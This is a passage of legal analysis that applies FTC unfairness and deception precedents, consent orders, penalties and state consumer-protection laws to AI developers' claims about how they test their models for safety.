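This argument is weaker if customers never read the policy, since it could not then have reassured them. Ambro did not have to address that objection because Wyndham did not raise it. He also left open whether customers could have avoided the harm if Wyndham had made no promise. The FTC could argue that they could not, because travellers have no practical way to inspect a hotel's network.

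A bank that chose an AI model because of the developer's published test results would be in much the same position as Wyndham's guests. If the results were misleading, the bank would have lost its chance to choose a safer supplier. A bystander harmed by someone else's use of the model could not have avoided the harm whatever the developer had published, so in an unfairness case the developer's promise would add little to the argument that the harm was unavoidable.

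### What Wyndham could have foreseen

Constitutional due process requires the law to give people fair notice of what it forbids. Wyndham said the FTC had never told companies which security measures they needed. It claimed a right to know the agency's requirements with "ascertainable certainty", a strict standard that courts had applied when an agency enforced its own interpretation of a rule and expected judges to defer to that interpretation.

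Ambro explained why companies need more warning when a court defers to an agency's reading of a statute. A court interpreting the statute itself looks for the best reading, which a company's lawyers can predict by using the same methods, but an agency could choose any reasonable reading and might be influenced by politics. Wyndham, however, had said at least seven times during the case that there was no FTC interpretation to which the court should defer. On that view, the judges were interpreting the statute for themselves, and Wyndham was entitled only to notice of what the statute meant. The Supreme Court ended deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so companies now have less reason to claim the stricter notice standard.

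A civil law that regulates business fails for lack of notice only if it is so vague that it amounts to no standard at all. A company has fair notice if it can reasonably foresee that a court could find its conduct within the statute. The FTC therefore did not have to publish a list of required security measures in advance. Wyndham could tell from section 45(n) that a court would compare the likely harm to consumers with the cost of preventing it, and could make that comparison itself. Ambro accepted that some cases would be close, but said that due process does not entitle a company to rules precise enough to prevent that.

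Salas had reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. Courts regularly find people negligent for unreasonable conduct without a prior list of forbidden acts, and she saw no reason to treat data security differently. She also thought such a fast-changing field needed a flexible standard.

The alleged facts made the question easier. Ambro noted that the FTC accused Wyndham of having no firewall at all at critical points and no encryption on certain customer files, rather than weak versions of either. The FTC also alleged that the company never made some users change their default passwords. In his view, Wyndham could hardly have missed the risk of losing in court after hackers had broken in twice.

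Wyndham also had public guidance. A 2007 FTC guide for businesses recommended firewalls, strong passwords and a plan for responding to breaches, and advised companies to consider encrypting stored data. The agency had also published complaints against other companies, and Ambro set its 2006 allegations against CardSystems Solutions beside those against Wyndham to show how closely they matched. He agreed with Wyndham that consent orders were of little use as guidance, since companies admit no liability in them. The complaints at least showed which practices the commissioners considered unfair. He wondered whether it was fair to expect businesses in 2008 to read such documents, but Wyndham had not claimed that it was unaware of them.

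A developer that released a powerful model without testing it for dangerous abilities would have a weak fair-notice defence, particularly if one of its earlier models had already caused the same kind of harm. The defence would be stronger for a developer that tested its model but allowed fewer attempts per task than some competitors did, because it could argue that it had no warning that this might be too few.

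### What the courts left open, and how the case ended

No court found that Wyndham had broken the law. Salas wrote that "a liability determination is for another day" and that her ruling did not give the FTC a "blank check" to sue every business that hackers had attacked. Ambro did not decide whether Wyndham's security failed the cost-benefit comparison, or whether the FTC must prove anything beyond the conditions in section 45(n) to show unfairness.

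The FTC and Wyndham settled in December 2015, shortly after an administrative judge ruled against the agency's staff in a data-security case against LabMD. The settlement was a 20-year federal court order, and the terms the FTC announced included no fine. Wyndham had to set up a comprehensive security programme for payment card data and have it audited every year. If another breach exposed more than 10,000 card numbers, the company had to obtain an assessment of the breach and give it to the FTC within 10 days.

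The yearly audit had to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), the card industry's own standard for businesses that accept cards. The FTC added requirements to address how the hackers had got in. The auditor had to certify that Wyndham treated its franchisees' networks as "untrusted", so that a hacker who broke into one hotel could not move freely into the rest of the network. The auditor also had to certify its own independence from Wyndham and how far the company had followed a formal risk assessment process.

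If the auditor certified full compliance, the FTC would consider Wyndham to have met the order's broader requirement for a security programme. Wyndham would lose that protection if it deceived the auditor or made significant changes to its system after the audit. The order therefore gave Wyndham the certainty that the Third Circuit had said the company could not demand from the statute. It also named a specific standard and required an outside auditor to check compliance each year, while Wyndham's old policy had promised "industry standard practices" without naming a standard.

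Ropes & Gray, a law firm that had represented Wyndham, noted in *Wyndham and FTC Agree to Consent Order Ending Data Security Breach Litigation* (2015) that the order covered only payment card data, whereas the FTC's orders typically cover all personal information. The order also bound only Wyndham. In *Wyndham, FTC Pleased with Settlement*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), the lawyer Ingis stressed that the order was not a law or a new regulation. Another hotel company could use a PCI DSS certificate as evidence that its security was reasonable, but it could not rely on Wyndham's order for immunity. The FTC's additions to the industry standard suggest that it did not consider the standard sufficient for a network like Wyndham's.

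A similar order against an AI developer would need a detailed testing standard and independent auditors able to apply it. Without an equivalent of PCI DSS to cite, the FTC would have to write more of the requirements itself or leave more to the auditor's judgement.

### A promise can show what the company knew

Salas rejected the fair-notice defence, pointing to the FTC's guidance and to Wyndham's own references to "industry standard practices" and "commercially reasonable efforts". A company that tells customers it provides reasonable security will struggle to argue that it could not have known what reasonable security was. More specific statements weaken the defence further. Wyndham's policy named encryption and firewalls, so it is hard to believe the company had never considered them.

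AI frameworks contain similar statements. OpenAI, for example, writes in its framework that a one-time elicitation gives only a lower bound on a model's capabilities. If OpenAI released a model after a single round of testing and treated the result as the upper limit of its capabilities, an enforcer could quote that sentence to show that the company knew the model might be capable of more.

A company's safety promise is evidence in an unfairness case, but it does not settle the case. A company may promise more protection than a cost-benefit comparison would require. Breaking that promise could be deceptive without being unfair, because the missing protection might have cost consumers more than it saved them.

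A company also cannot reduce its duty under unfairness law by promising less. Wyndham's policy disclaimed any guarantee of security, and Wyndham argued that it did not cover the hotels' data. Those points mattered to the deception count, but the unfairness count rested on the company's conduct and the harm to its customers. A developer that leaves a danger out of its framework could still be liable for unfairness if the danger caused substantial harm that consumers could not avoid and that the developer could have prevented cheaply.

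## What an FTC order adds, and what a first breach costs

A company that violates Section 5 for the first time usually pays no civil penalty. The FTC normally cannot get civil penalties for unfair or deceptive conduct alone, but it can seek them when a company breaks an FTC rule or a consent order, according to *What Can You Buy for $51,744*, an article by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Most first cases therefore end with an order, and the company risks a large penalty only if it later breaks that order.

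The maximum civil penalty is $53,088 per violation (eCFR, *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*, 2025). The figure normally rises with inflation every January. It did not rise in 2026 because a government shutdown had kept officials from producing the October 2025 price data needed for the calculation. White House budget director Vought told agencies to keep using the 2025 amounts (*Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, 2026).

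The total penalty depends on how a court counts violations. Under the Act, each day of a continuing failure to obey a Commission order is a separate offence, so a developer that ignored a required test for a year could owe up to about $19.4 million. Penalties for false statements can add up faster. In a 1981 case against Reader's Digest, a federal appeals court treated each of nearly 18 million mailings as a violation. It upheld a penalty of $1.75 million, about ten cents per mailing, so the maximum is a poor guide to what a company will pay.

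### Money for consumers after AMG

Until 2021, the FTC could often get money for a first violation by suing in federal court under Section 13(b). It asked the judge to order restitution, which repays customers, or disgorgement, which takes away the company's gains. The Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) describes this as the agency's main way of getting money in such cases.

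The Supreme Court ended the practice in a case about payday loans. A district court had ordered the lender, Scott Tucker, to pay $1.27 billion, according to Justia's *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021). The justices unanimously reversed the award, holding that the permanent injunction Section 13(b) authorises does not include restitution or disgorgement.

The FTC can still seek refunds under Section 19 of the Act, but the process is slower. Cleary Gottlieb's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) explains that the agency must first win a cease-and-desist order in its own administrative proceedings. It then has to persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Deception doesn't require that proof, so a developer that honestly overrated its safety tests could be liable for deception and still keep the subscription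 fees it earned from the claim.

A company that breaks a specific FTC rule can face penalties in its first case. The National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026) gives examples involving telemarketing, "Made in USA" labels and customer reviews, but none involving AI safety testing. The FTC can also seek penalties from a company that knew the Commission had already condemned the same practice in a case against someone else. But consent orders don't count as such condemnations, and most of the privacy and security cases ended in settlements.

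A company can also agree to pay as part of a settlement, as TRUSTe did in 2014. But since *AMG*, the FTC has less leverage over a company that refuses. California's attorney general has more leverage under SB 53, which allows a penalty for a first violation.

### What Google, Facebook and Twitter paid

In 2011, Google settled FTC charges over Buzz, its social network, under an order not to misrepresent its privacy practices. In 2012, the FTC alleged that Google had told users of Apple's Safari browser that the default settings would keep Google from tracking them for advertising, and had then bypassed those settings. Google agreed to pay $22.5 million, then a record for violating an FTC order but less than 0.1% of its revenue that year.

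Facebook accepted an FTC order in 2012. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue, to settle allegations that it had violated the order by misleading users about their control over their personal information, including what it shared with apps their friends used. Twitter, under an order from 2011, agreed in 2022 to pay $150 million, roughly a dollar for each user involved, to settle similar allegations. The FTC alleged that Twitter had asked more than 140 million users for phone numbers or email addresses to secure their accounts, then also used that information to target advertising.

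All three companies settled, so the amounts were negotiated, and no court decided what penalties the alleged breaches deserved. Google's cases show that an order can cover more than the product that prompted it. The first concerned a social network and the second a web browser, but the same ban on misrepresentation covered both. If an AI developer accepted a similarly broad order over a false claim about one model's hacking ability, it could owe penalties for a false claim about a later model's knowledge of biology.

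### A current example: GoDaddy

The web host GoDaddy advertised "award-winning security". According to the FTC's *GoDaddy Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2025), the company failed to keep track of its equipment, manage software updates or monitor its systems for threats. The FTC alleged that intruders repeatedly got into customers' websites between 2019 and 2022. It charged GoDaddy with unfair security practices, misrepresenting its security, and falsely claiming to follow Privacy Shield. The FTC finalized the consent order in May 2025 by a 3–0 vote, although one commissioner disagreed with the Privacy Shield count.

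The order first bars GoDaddy from misrepresenting how well it protects its hosting services and customers' data, which security techniques it uses, or whether it follows a programme run by a government or a standard-setting body. Section 5 already forbade most of these misrepresentations, but a new one could now bring a civil penalty.

GoDaddy must also run a security programme with measures aimed at the failures in the complaint. It must require multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides a password, for employees, contractors and customers who use its hosting tools, teiss' *FTC finalizes security order against GoDaddy over data breach failures* reported. It must also encrypt the connections through which other software exchanges data with its systems, limit the rate of requests and monitor for attacks, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

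An independent assessor must review GoDaddy's programme at the start and then every two years. A senior executive must certify compliance to the FTC each year, and the company must report further security incidents. The order lasts 20 years, with certain exceptions, so a developer that signed a similar one in 2026 would remain under it until 2046.

GoDaddy pointed out that it had admitted no fault and paid no penalty. It expected "minimal financial impact" from complying and said it had already put some of the required measures in place, according to PYMNTS's *GoDaddy to Settle FTC Charges of 'Unreasonable Security Practices'*. That forecast may be accurate for compliance costs, but it leaves out the penalty the company risks if it makes another false claim in the next two decades.

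### Orders to delete a model

An FTC order can also require a company to delete wrongly obtained data and any "affected work product", including AI models trained on that data (Whitney and Norman, 2024, *Real Risks of Fake Data*). One such settlement was with Everalbum, a photo-storage app. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about when it applied face recognition to their pictures and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. The company had to delete the face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos.

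Deletion is meant to stop a company from profiting from data it should not have had. Whitney and Norman argue that it also deters companies more than a relatively small fine would, since a model may be among their most valuable assets. But deletion is difficult to carry out because the company needs records showing which data went into which model, and the FTC needs a way to check that the model is gone. Because the agency has obtained deletion orders through settlements, their legal limits remain largely untested.

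Deleting the model would be a suitable remedy if a developer had trained it on customers' conversations after promising not to. Deletion fits a false claim about testing less well, because the developer may have built the model entirely from data it had a right to use. The FTC could more easily justify an order to correct the claim, or to stop making it until the developer had run the tests.

### Why the court threw out the LabMD order

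The FTC can collect a penalty only if a court can tell whether the company broke the order. That was the problem in its case against LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory. According to the Eleventh Circuit's *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*, the billing manager's computer had the file-sharing program LimeWire on it, against company policy. In 2008 the security firm Tiversa used LimeWire to download a 1,718-page file containing the personal information of 9,300 people. After LabMD refused to buy its services, Tiversa arranged for the file to reach the FTC.

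The FTC charged LabMD with unfairness in 2013. An administrative law judge dismissed the case because the agency's staff had not proved that LabMD's security failures caused or were likely to cause substantial injury. The Commission overruled him in 2016 and ordered LabMD to maintain a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. LabMD appealed, although it had stopped operating.

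In 2018 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, vacated the order. Judge Tjoflat explained why by imagining an attempt to enforce it. The FTC tells a court that LabMD's programme is unreasonable because it lacks a measure he called "x". LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable programme doesn't need x, and an equally qualified expert for the FTC disagrees. Since x isn't in the order, the judge has no basis for choosing between them. The FTC therefore cannot prove a violation by clear and convincing evidence, the standard for holding a company in contempt.

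A judge who ordered LabMD to add x anyway would be rewriting the order after the fact. If x was not enough, the FTC could ask the court to require y and then z, until the court was in effect managing the company's security. Tjoflat held that Commission orders and court injunctions have to meet the same standard of specificity, because breaking either can bring severe penalties. He thought a narrow order could have worked, such as one requiring LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorised programs.

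Wyndham had lost a vagueness argument three years earlier, but that argument was about the statute. Tjoflat assumed, without deciding, that unreasonable security can be unfair, and asked whether the resulting order was enforceable. The privacy blog TeachPrivacy observed that he had seemingly avoided a conflict with *Wyndham*. After both rulings, the FTC can still accuse a company of falling below a general standard, but when it issues an order, it needs to specify more precisely what the company must do.

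The Eleventh Circuit's ruling matters beyond its three states because a company can challenge a Commission order in any circuit where it does business. A developer with customers across the country could therefore choose the Eleventh. A company that settles normally gives up its right to challenge the order, but it might still argue that the order was too vague if the FTC later sought a penalty.

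### More specific orders, and what "adequate" AI testing would need

The FTC changed its standard terms the next year. *New and improved FTC data security orders* (Smith, 2020), by the agency's consumer protection director, cites seven orders from 2019, including the D-Link settlement. These orders kept the general duty to run a security programme but added specific safeguards. Equifax, a credit bureau, had to train its employees, control access to data, install software fixes and use encryption, according to Alston & Bird's *FTC Blog Post Highlights Efforts to Strengthen Data Security Orders* (2020). If Equifax had then used no encryption, the FTC could have cited a specific requirement and avoided the battle of experts that Tjoflat described.

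The new orders also required more from outside assessors. LabMD's assessor would have had to explain why the company's safeguards were appropriate and certify that they worked. Under the 2019 terms, assessors also had to identify the evidence for their conclusions, including interviews and independent samples. They could not withhold their working papers from the FTC by claiming they were trade secrets, and the agency could replace an assessor who did poor work.

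Sperry (2020) wrote in *The FTC Still Has a Long Way to Go* that the changes dealt with only a small part of the problems he saw in the FTC's case-by-case approach to data security.

An order requiring an AI developer to test its models "adequately" would probably fail for the same reason the LabMD order did. Suppose the developer gave a model ten attempts at each hacking task, and the FTC's expert testified that it should have allowed a hundred. If the order didn't give a number or a way of choosing one, the judge would again have to decide whether to believe the FTC's expert or the developer's.

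The FTC could instead require a hundred attempts per task, specify the tools the model must have, and make the developer keep a record of every run. An investigator could check each of those requirements. But the order might last 20 years, and a test that challenges today's models may be trivial for the next generation, so the developer could keep running an obsolete test and still comply fully.

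The FTC could try to solve this by letting an outside assessor choose new tests each year. A court might object that the assessor was deciding what the order required after it was issued, much as Tjoflat feared judges would have to do. The Commission can also reopen and amend an order when circumstances change, which would give the developer clear notice of each new requirement but would take time.

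The FTC could also order the developer to follow its own published framework. That would work for a promise to evaluate every covered model before release, but copying a promise of "state-of-the-art evaluations" into an order would not make it any easier to enforce.

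## FTC cases about how well AI products work and were tested

Between 2023 and 2025, the FTC brought several cases over AI products that it alleged did not work as advertised or had not been properly tested. The products included a text detector, face recognition software, a weapons scanner and a legal chatbot, all much narrower than a frontier model. The law requires companies to have evidence for objective claims, and for these products that evidence had to come mainly from tests. All the companies settled, so the FTC never had to prove its allegations.

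### Workado: an accuracy figure from the wrong kind of text

Workado sold an "AI Content Detector" that estimated whether a person or an AI had written a piece of text. The company told marketers, students and others that the detector was 98.3% accurate on writing from ChatGPT, Claude and similar systems. According to the FTC's *Complaint* against Workado (2025), students in Norway had built the model behind the detector for an undergraduate thesis and trained it to tell research abstracts written by people from abstracts written by ChatGPT.

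Workado took its 98.3% figure from the students' published results for academic text, but it promoted the detector mainly for marketing copy and other plain writing. The students had also tested non-academic text. Their best accuracy on a mix of human and AI writing was 74.5%, and the model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written text. The FTC alleged that Workado ran no tests of its own to account for the difference.

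When the FTC announced the case against Workado, it gave 53% as the detector's accuracy on general-purpose content, and its consumer protection director said the product "did no better than a coin toss". In the complaint, however, the 53.2% covers only AI-written text, whereas overall accuracy also counts the human writing that the detector correctly clears. For example, a detector that caught 53 of 100 AI texts and cleared 96 of 100 human ones would be right 149 times out of 200, or 74.5% of the time. It would wrongly flag 4 of the human texts, while a coin toss would flag about 50. Still, 74.5% is far below 98.3%, so the case didn't depend on the looser figure.

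The FTC's *Decision and Order* against Workado, issued in August 2025, lasts 20 years and requires no payment. Workado must have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work. It must also keep records of its testing, including why it thinks the test data suit the "expected use cases". Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to make Workado submit its detector to outside testers. The FTC declined, saying the order already dealt adequately with the problem. Workado can therefore run its own tests, as long as qualified people conduct them objectively.

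### IntelliVision and DoNotPay: what the words of a claim require

IntelliVision sold face recognition software to manufacturers, some of whose products let people unlock a home security system with their face. It advertised that the software had "zero gender or racial bias" and was trained on "millions of faces", and told trade customers that the software's accuracy was among the highest on the market. The FTC's *Complaint* against IntelliVision compared these claims with tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency to which the company had submitted its algorithms.

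In NIST's tests, IntelliVision's error rates differed by sex and region of birth. As of December 2023, its algorithms were not among the 100 best on one common measure, how often a system fails to match two pictures of the same person. The FTC also alleged that IntelliVision had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people and used technology to create variants of those images.

The bias claim raised a harder question, because people disagree about whether software is biased when its error rates differ across groups or when its developers fail to take care to avoid disparities. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and later the FTC's chairman, argued in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) that the agency didn't have to choose a definition. He reasoned that because IntelliVision hadn't defined "bias", it needed evidence for every reasonable interpretation,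 including equal error rates. By that reasoning, a developer that calls its model "safe" may need evidence both that the model resists misuse and that its ordinary answers don't harm people.

The FTC finalized its order against IntelliVision in January 2025. The order bars the company from making claims about accuracy or lack of bias unless it has competent and reliable testing to support them. The *Decision and Order* proposed a month earlier also required IntelliVision to record how many images and people each test used, and any information that contradicted the results.

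According to the FTC's *DoNotPay, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), DoNotPay called its chatbot subscription service "the world's first robot lawyer" and said it could draft "ironclad" demand letters. The FTC alleged that the company had not tested whether the service performed at a lawyer's level and had not hired lawyers to check its work. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and stop making deceptive claims about the service's abilities.

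When a company's claim makes a comparison, the company has to test that comparison. If an AI developer says its model gives a would-be weapon maker no more help than an internet search, the developer needs to know how well people do with an internet search alone, because a score for the model by itself would not support the claim.

### Evolv: scanner settings and an "independent" test

More than 800 schools used Evolv's walk-through weapons scanners, according to Government Technology. The company advertised that the scanners could find weapons while ignoring harmless items, so visitors wouldn't have to empty their pockets. The FTC alleged that at average sensitivity settings the scanners failed to detect guns and knives reliably. At higher settings, the false alarm rate rose to as much as 50%, according to a second *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024). The agency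 said one knife the scanners missed was later used in a school stabbing.

Schools needed the scanner to find weapons and ignore harmless items at the same setting. Separate tests, each run at the setting that gave the best result, would not have shown that it could do both. An AI developer could create a similar false impression by using strict filters to measure how often a model refuses dangerous requests and looser filters to measure how useful it is.

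A second count concerned a test report from the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, which Evolv promoted as the work of a "fully independent third party". The FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design the experiment and had worked with the centre to remove negative information from the report. The alleged deception was about the test's independence, so this count didn't depend on how well the scanner worked. AI developers take a similar risk if they publish an outside evaluation as independent after helping to edit its findings.

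A federal court approved the settlement in December 2024. The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), requires evidence for claims about detection, false alarms and "testing, or the results of any testing". It also let certain schools cancel their contracts. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak objected that the FTC could not get this remedy under Section 13(b). Ferguson supported the cancellation right because it stopped future payments without giving refunds, but he thought it was at "the very edge" of the agency's authority.

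### Does the test fit the way people will use the product?

These cases support the rule that a claim about performance implies a test that fits the conditions of use, though the FTC has not stated this rule in general terms. Workado had tested its detector, but on the wrong kind of writing. The rule follows from the older requirement that a company have a reasonable basis for its claims, since few experts would accept results from research abstracts as proof of how a detector handles advertisements. No court has ruled on it in these cases, and a company that litigated might persuade a judge that its test was close enough.

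An AI model's conditions of use include whatever customers connect to it. If a developer tests a model that can only write text, then sells it with tools for browsing the web and running programs, the test results may be weak evidence of what the product can do. The developer would need to test the model with those tools or explain why the original results still apply.

### Claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability

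Workado could have tested a few hundred pieces of marketing copy and found that its detector's accuracy was far below 98%. A claim that a model cannot break into a company's network is harder to test, because no number of failed attempts can prove it. A test of 100 attempts would more likely than not miss an attack that works once in every 200 tries, and an attacker with a better prompt or an extra tool might succeed more often.

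A small, careless accuracy test can make a detector look better or worse than it is, but a careless search for dangerous abilities usually makes a model look safer than it is, because testers who make less effort find less. The company then saves money on testing and gets the result it would like to publish.

Another part of the IntelliVision case comes closest, among these cases, to involving a claim of absence. The company said its technology "ensures the system cannot be fooled by a photo or video image". The FTC alleged that the company's tests were not sufficient for such an unqualified claim and did not cover how the protection worked across demographic groups. IntelliVision settled, so nobody had to decide how many failed attempts to fool the system would have been enough to support the claim.

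IntelliVision knew what kinds of attack its claim covered, so its testers could have held up photographs and played videos of many different people. A tester looking for hacking ability doesn't have a complete list of the ways a model might succeed, and users may invent new ones after the model's release. The conditions of use also include people trying to make the model do harm, so a test with ordinary customers' prompts would not reflect those conditions.

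The standard in the FTC's recent orders may be difficult to apply to claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Under the Workado order, tests count only if the profession generally accepts that they "yield accurate and reliable results". If specialists have no agreed way to rule out a dangerous ability, a developer under a similar order might be unable to claim that its model lacks it. The developer could still make the narrower claim that a stated number of attempts to elicit it, with stated tools, all failed.

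### Rite Aid: failing to test as an unfair practice

In 2023, the FTC brought a case against the drugstore chain Rite Aid that was based on inadequate testing and did not depend on a false claim. Rite Aid had used face recognition to look for people it suspected of earlier crimes in its stores. Most entries in its database included instructions for employees to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused, according to Manatt's *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition*.

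The FTC alleged that Rite Aid neither tested nor asked about the system's accuracy before using it. Manatt noted that Rite Aid's suppliers had disclaimed the accuracy of their technology. The system allegedly produced thousands of false matches and was more likely to do so in stores in mostly Black and Asian communities than in mostly white ones. Some of these errors involved flagging the same person at dozens of stores across the country.

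The FTC charged this conduct as unfair. Shoppers could hardly avoid the harm because they had no practical way to check whether a store's system would misidentify them as thieves. Testing the system first would probably have been a small burden compared with the harm of thousands of false accusations. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition, as Zahn (2023) reported in *Rite Aid banned from use of facial recognition in stores*. But it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations and described the system as a pilot in a limited number of stores, according to Progressive Grocer.

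Rite Aid had bought its system from other companies, so the case also matters to businesses that use AI developers' models. A hospital that installs a model to sort patients by urgency could face an unfairness claim if it never asked how the developer had tested the model and patients were harmed.

### Rytr: an order the FTC withdrew

The FTC has since become more cautious about unfairness claims over AI. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with a feature that generated testimonials and reviews. In 2024, the agency obtained a consent order barring Rytr from offering such services, on the theory that they probably helped users write false or misleading reviews. The FTC set the order aside on 22 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025). The agency said it should not condemn a technology "simply because it potentially could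 be used in a problematic manner".

The FTC set aside its final order against Rytr for two main reasons, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. It concluded that the facts in its complaint did not amount to a violation of Section 5. It also found that the order did not benefit consumers and placed an undue burden on AI innovation. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had told the agency to review all its final orders and, where appropriate, seek to change or withdraw those that imposed such a burden.

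The law firm Hogan Lovells expects the FTC to want evidence of consumer harm before it uses its unfairness power (*In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*). Rite Aid's case would come closer to meeting that condition, because the FTC alleged that false matches had already led employees to confront innocent shoppers. A claim that a developer acted unfairly just by releasing a model that criminals could misuse would look more like the Rytr case, in which the FTC set aside its order.

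Deception cases about performance appear safer. When the FTC withdrew the Rytr order, it said it would still act against those who "deceive consumers about the capabilities of their generative AI", as quoted in Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order*. It had also finalized the Workado order by a 3–0 vote a month after the AI Action Plan came out. A case about a developer's false statement of how it tested its model would be among those the agency says it still wants to bring.

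New commissioners could change these limits by reading Section 5 more broadly. Only two of the Commission's five seats were filled when it withdrew the Rytr order, both by Republicans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025). For now, the decision means that an AI company under a consent order can hope to have it withdrawn early, as Rytr's was after about a year.

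## State attorneys general and misleading claims about AI accuracy

State attorneys general mostly use general consumer protection statutes that predate chatbots against misleading claims about AI products. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) reported in July that attorneys general were policing AI products with consumer protection, licensing, privacy and advertising laws. The consumer protection statutes often allow civil penalties for a first violation, which Section 5 normally does not.

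### What a state has to prove, and what it can demand

California can seek up to $2,500 per violation under its Unfair Competition Law, and Texas can seek up to $10,000 under its own statute. If a company made a false claim to 1,000 customers in each state, and the courts counted each customer as a separate violation, it could owe up to $2.5 million in California and $10 million in Texas.

A company can often break a state statute without meaning to deceive anyone, as it can under Section 5, but states differ on how intent affects the penalty. A Massachusetts court can impose a civil penalty only if the company knew or should have known that it was breaking the law. Oregon requires a wilful violation, and its lawyers alleged one when they sued OpenAI in November, according to KLCC's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). A California court can penalize an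 innocent mistake, but it can consider wilfulness when setting the amount.

Private customers usually have to prove more than an attorney general does. California's statute, as published on Justia, requires a private plaintiff to have suffered an injury and lost money or property, while the attorney general doesn't have to show either. This makes it easier for an attorney general to bring a case over an AI safety document, because few customers could prove that they lost money by trusting a sentence in a frontier AI framework.

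Many attorneys general also have investigative powers like the FTC's. The Texas attorney general, for example, can issue civil investigative demands and take sworn testimony before filing a lawsuit. In October 2026, Arizona's attorney general asked a court to make the gaming platform Roblox hand over documents about children's safety, as Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026) reported. She said Roblox had given incomplete answers to an investigation that is partly about whether it misrepresented its safety to parents.

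An attorney general's office that obtains a developer's test records needs staff who can interpret them. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced plans in 2025 to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*). Without such staff, a state might establish that a developer ran an evaluation but not notice that its testers made little effort to elicit the model's capabilities.

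### California's Unfair Competition Law

The UCL forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business act or practice. Lawyers call these its three prongs, and a business can be liable under any one of them.

The unlawful prong of California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) covers breaches of other laws, such as the state's separate False Advertising Law. A company that breaks that law by exaggerating its software's accuracy also breaks the UCL.

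The unfair prong can cover conduct that no other law forbids. California courts have not settled on one test for it in consumer cases. Some judges weigh the harm of the practice against its usefulness, some require that it conflict with a policy the legislature has already written into law, and some use much the same conditions as the FTC's unfairness test. A developer that skipped a safety test without saying anything false about it could win or lose depending on which test the judge chose.

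Under the fraudulent prong, the attorney general has to show that members of the public are likely to be deceived, but not that the company knew its claim was false or that anyone believed it. Even an accurate figure can mislead. Suppose a developer truthfully advertises that its medical chatbot is 95% accurate but doesn't mention that accuracy falls to 60% in Spanish. Spanish-speaking patients could reasonably take the 95% to apply to them.

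Like the attorney general, district attorneys can seek UCL penalties, and so can the city attorneys of cities with more than 750,000 people, according to the statute's text in Counsel Stack's *California § 17206*. The False Advertising Law carries its own penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, as Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17536* shows. UCL penalties are normally added to penalties under other laws, so one false advertisement could cost a company up to $5,000. The judge must impose a penalty for each violation, but can keep it small after considering how serious the conduct was, how long it lasted and what the company can afford.

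The total penalty depends mostly on how the judge counts violations, which the statute does not define. A false sentence on a website might count once, for a maximum of $2,500. If the judge counted each of 100,000 Californian subscribers who saw the sentence, the maximum would be $250 million. SB 53's top penalty for a single violation, $1 million, equals the maximum for only 400 UCL violations, so a false claim in mass advertising could cost a developer more under the UCL. The UCL would be less useful against a claim deep inside a framework, because the state might struggle to show that many people had seen it.

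### Texas's broader reading of deception

The Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act (DTPA) forbids "false, misleading, or deceptive acts or practices" but has no general ban on unfair ones, so a Texas case over a carelessly tested model would usually need a misleading statement or omission. Some of the practices the statute lists, such as withholding known information to induce a sale, also require proof of intent.

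Texas interprets deception very broadly. *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (Bracewell and Syed, 2026) explains that the state claims the power to pursue a deceptive practice whether or not any consumer relied on it or suffered harm. Individual Texans who sue must show that they relied on the practice to their detriment. Bracewell and Syed's law firm represented Google against Texas, so they have reason to stress how aggressive the state is, but they cite the state's own court filings.

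In one of those filings, a November 2025 lawsuit against Roblox, Texas cited a 2009 blog post and a 2013 magazine interview among the company's allegedly misleading statements about safety. An attorney general taking the same approach to an AI developer could cite its safety framework, or an old interview with its chief executive, without identifying a Texas resident who had read either.

Companies have challenged the state's approach. TikTok has argued that its users are not "consumers" under the DTPA because the app is free, and a developer could say the same about a free chatbot. As of February 2026, the Texas Supreme Court had not decided the question. In January 2025, a Texas appeals court agreed with Google that the state's courts lacked jurisdiction over it because its employees had directed the allegedly misleading statements from outside Texas. A San Francisco developer that publishes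 one framework worldwide could try the same defence.

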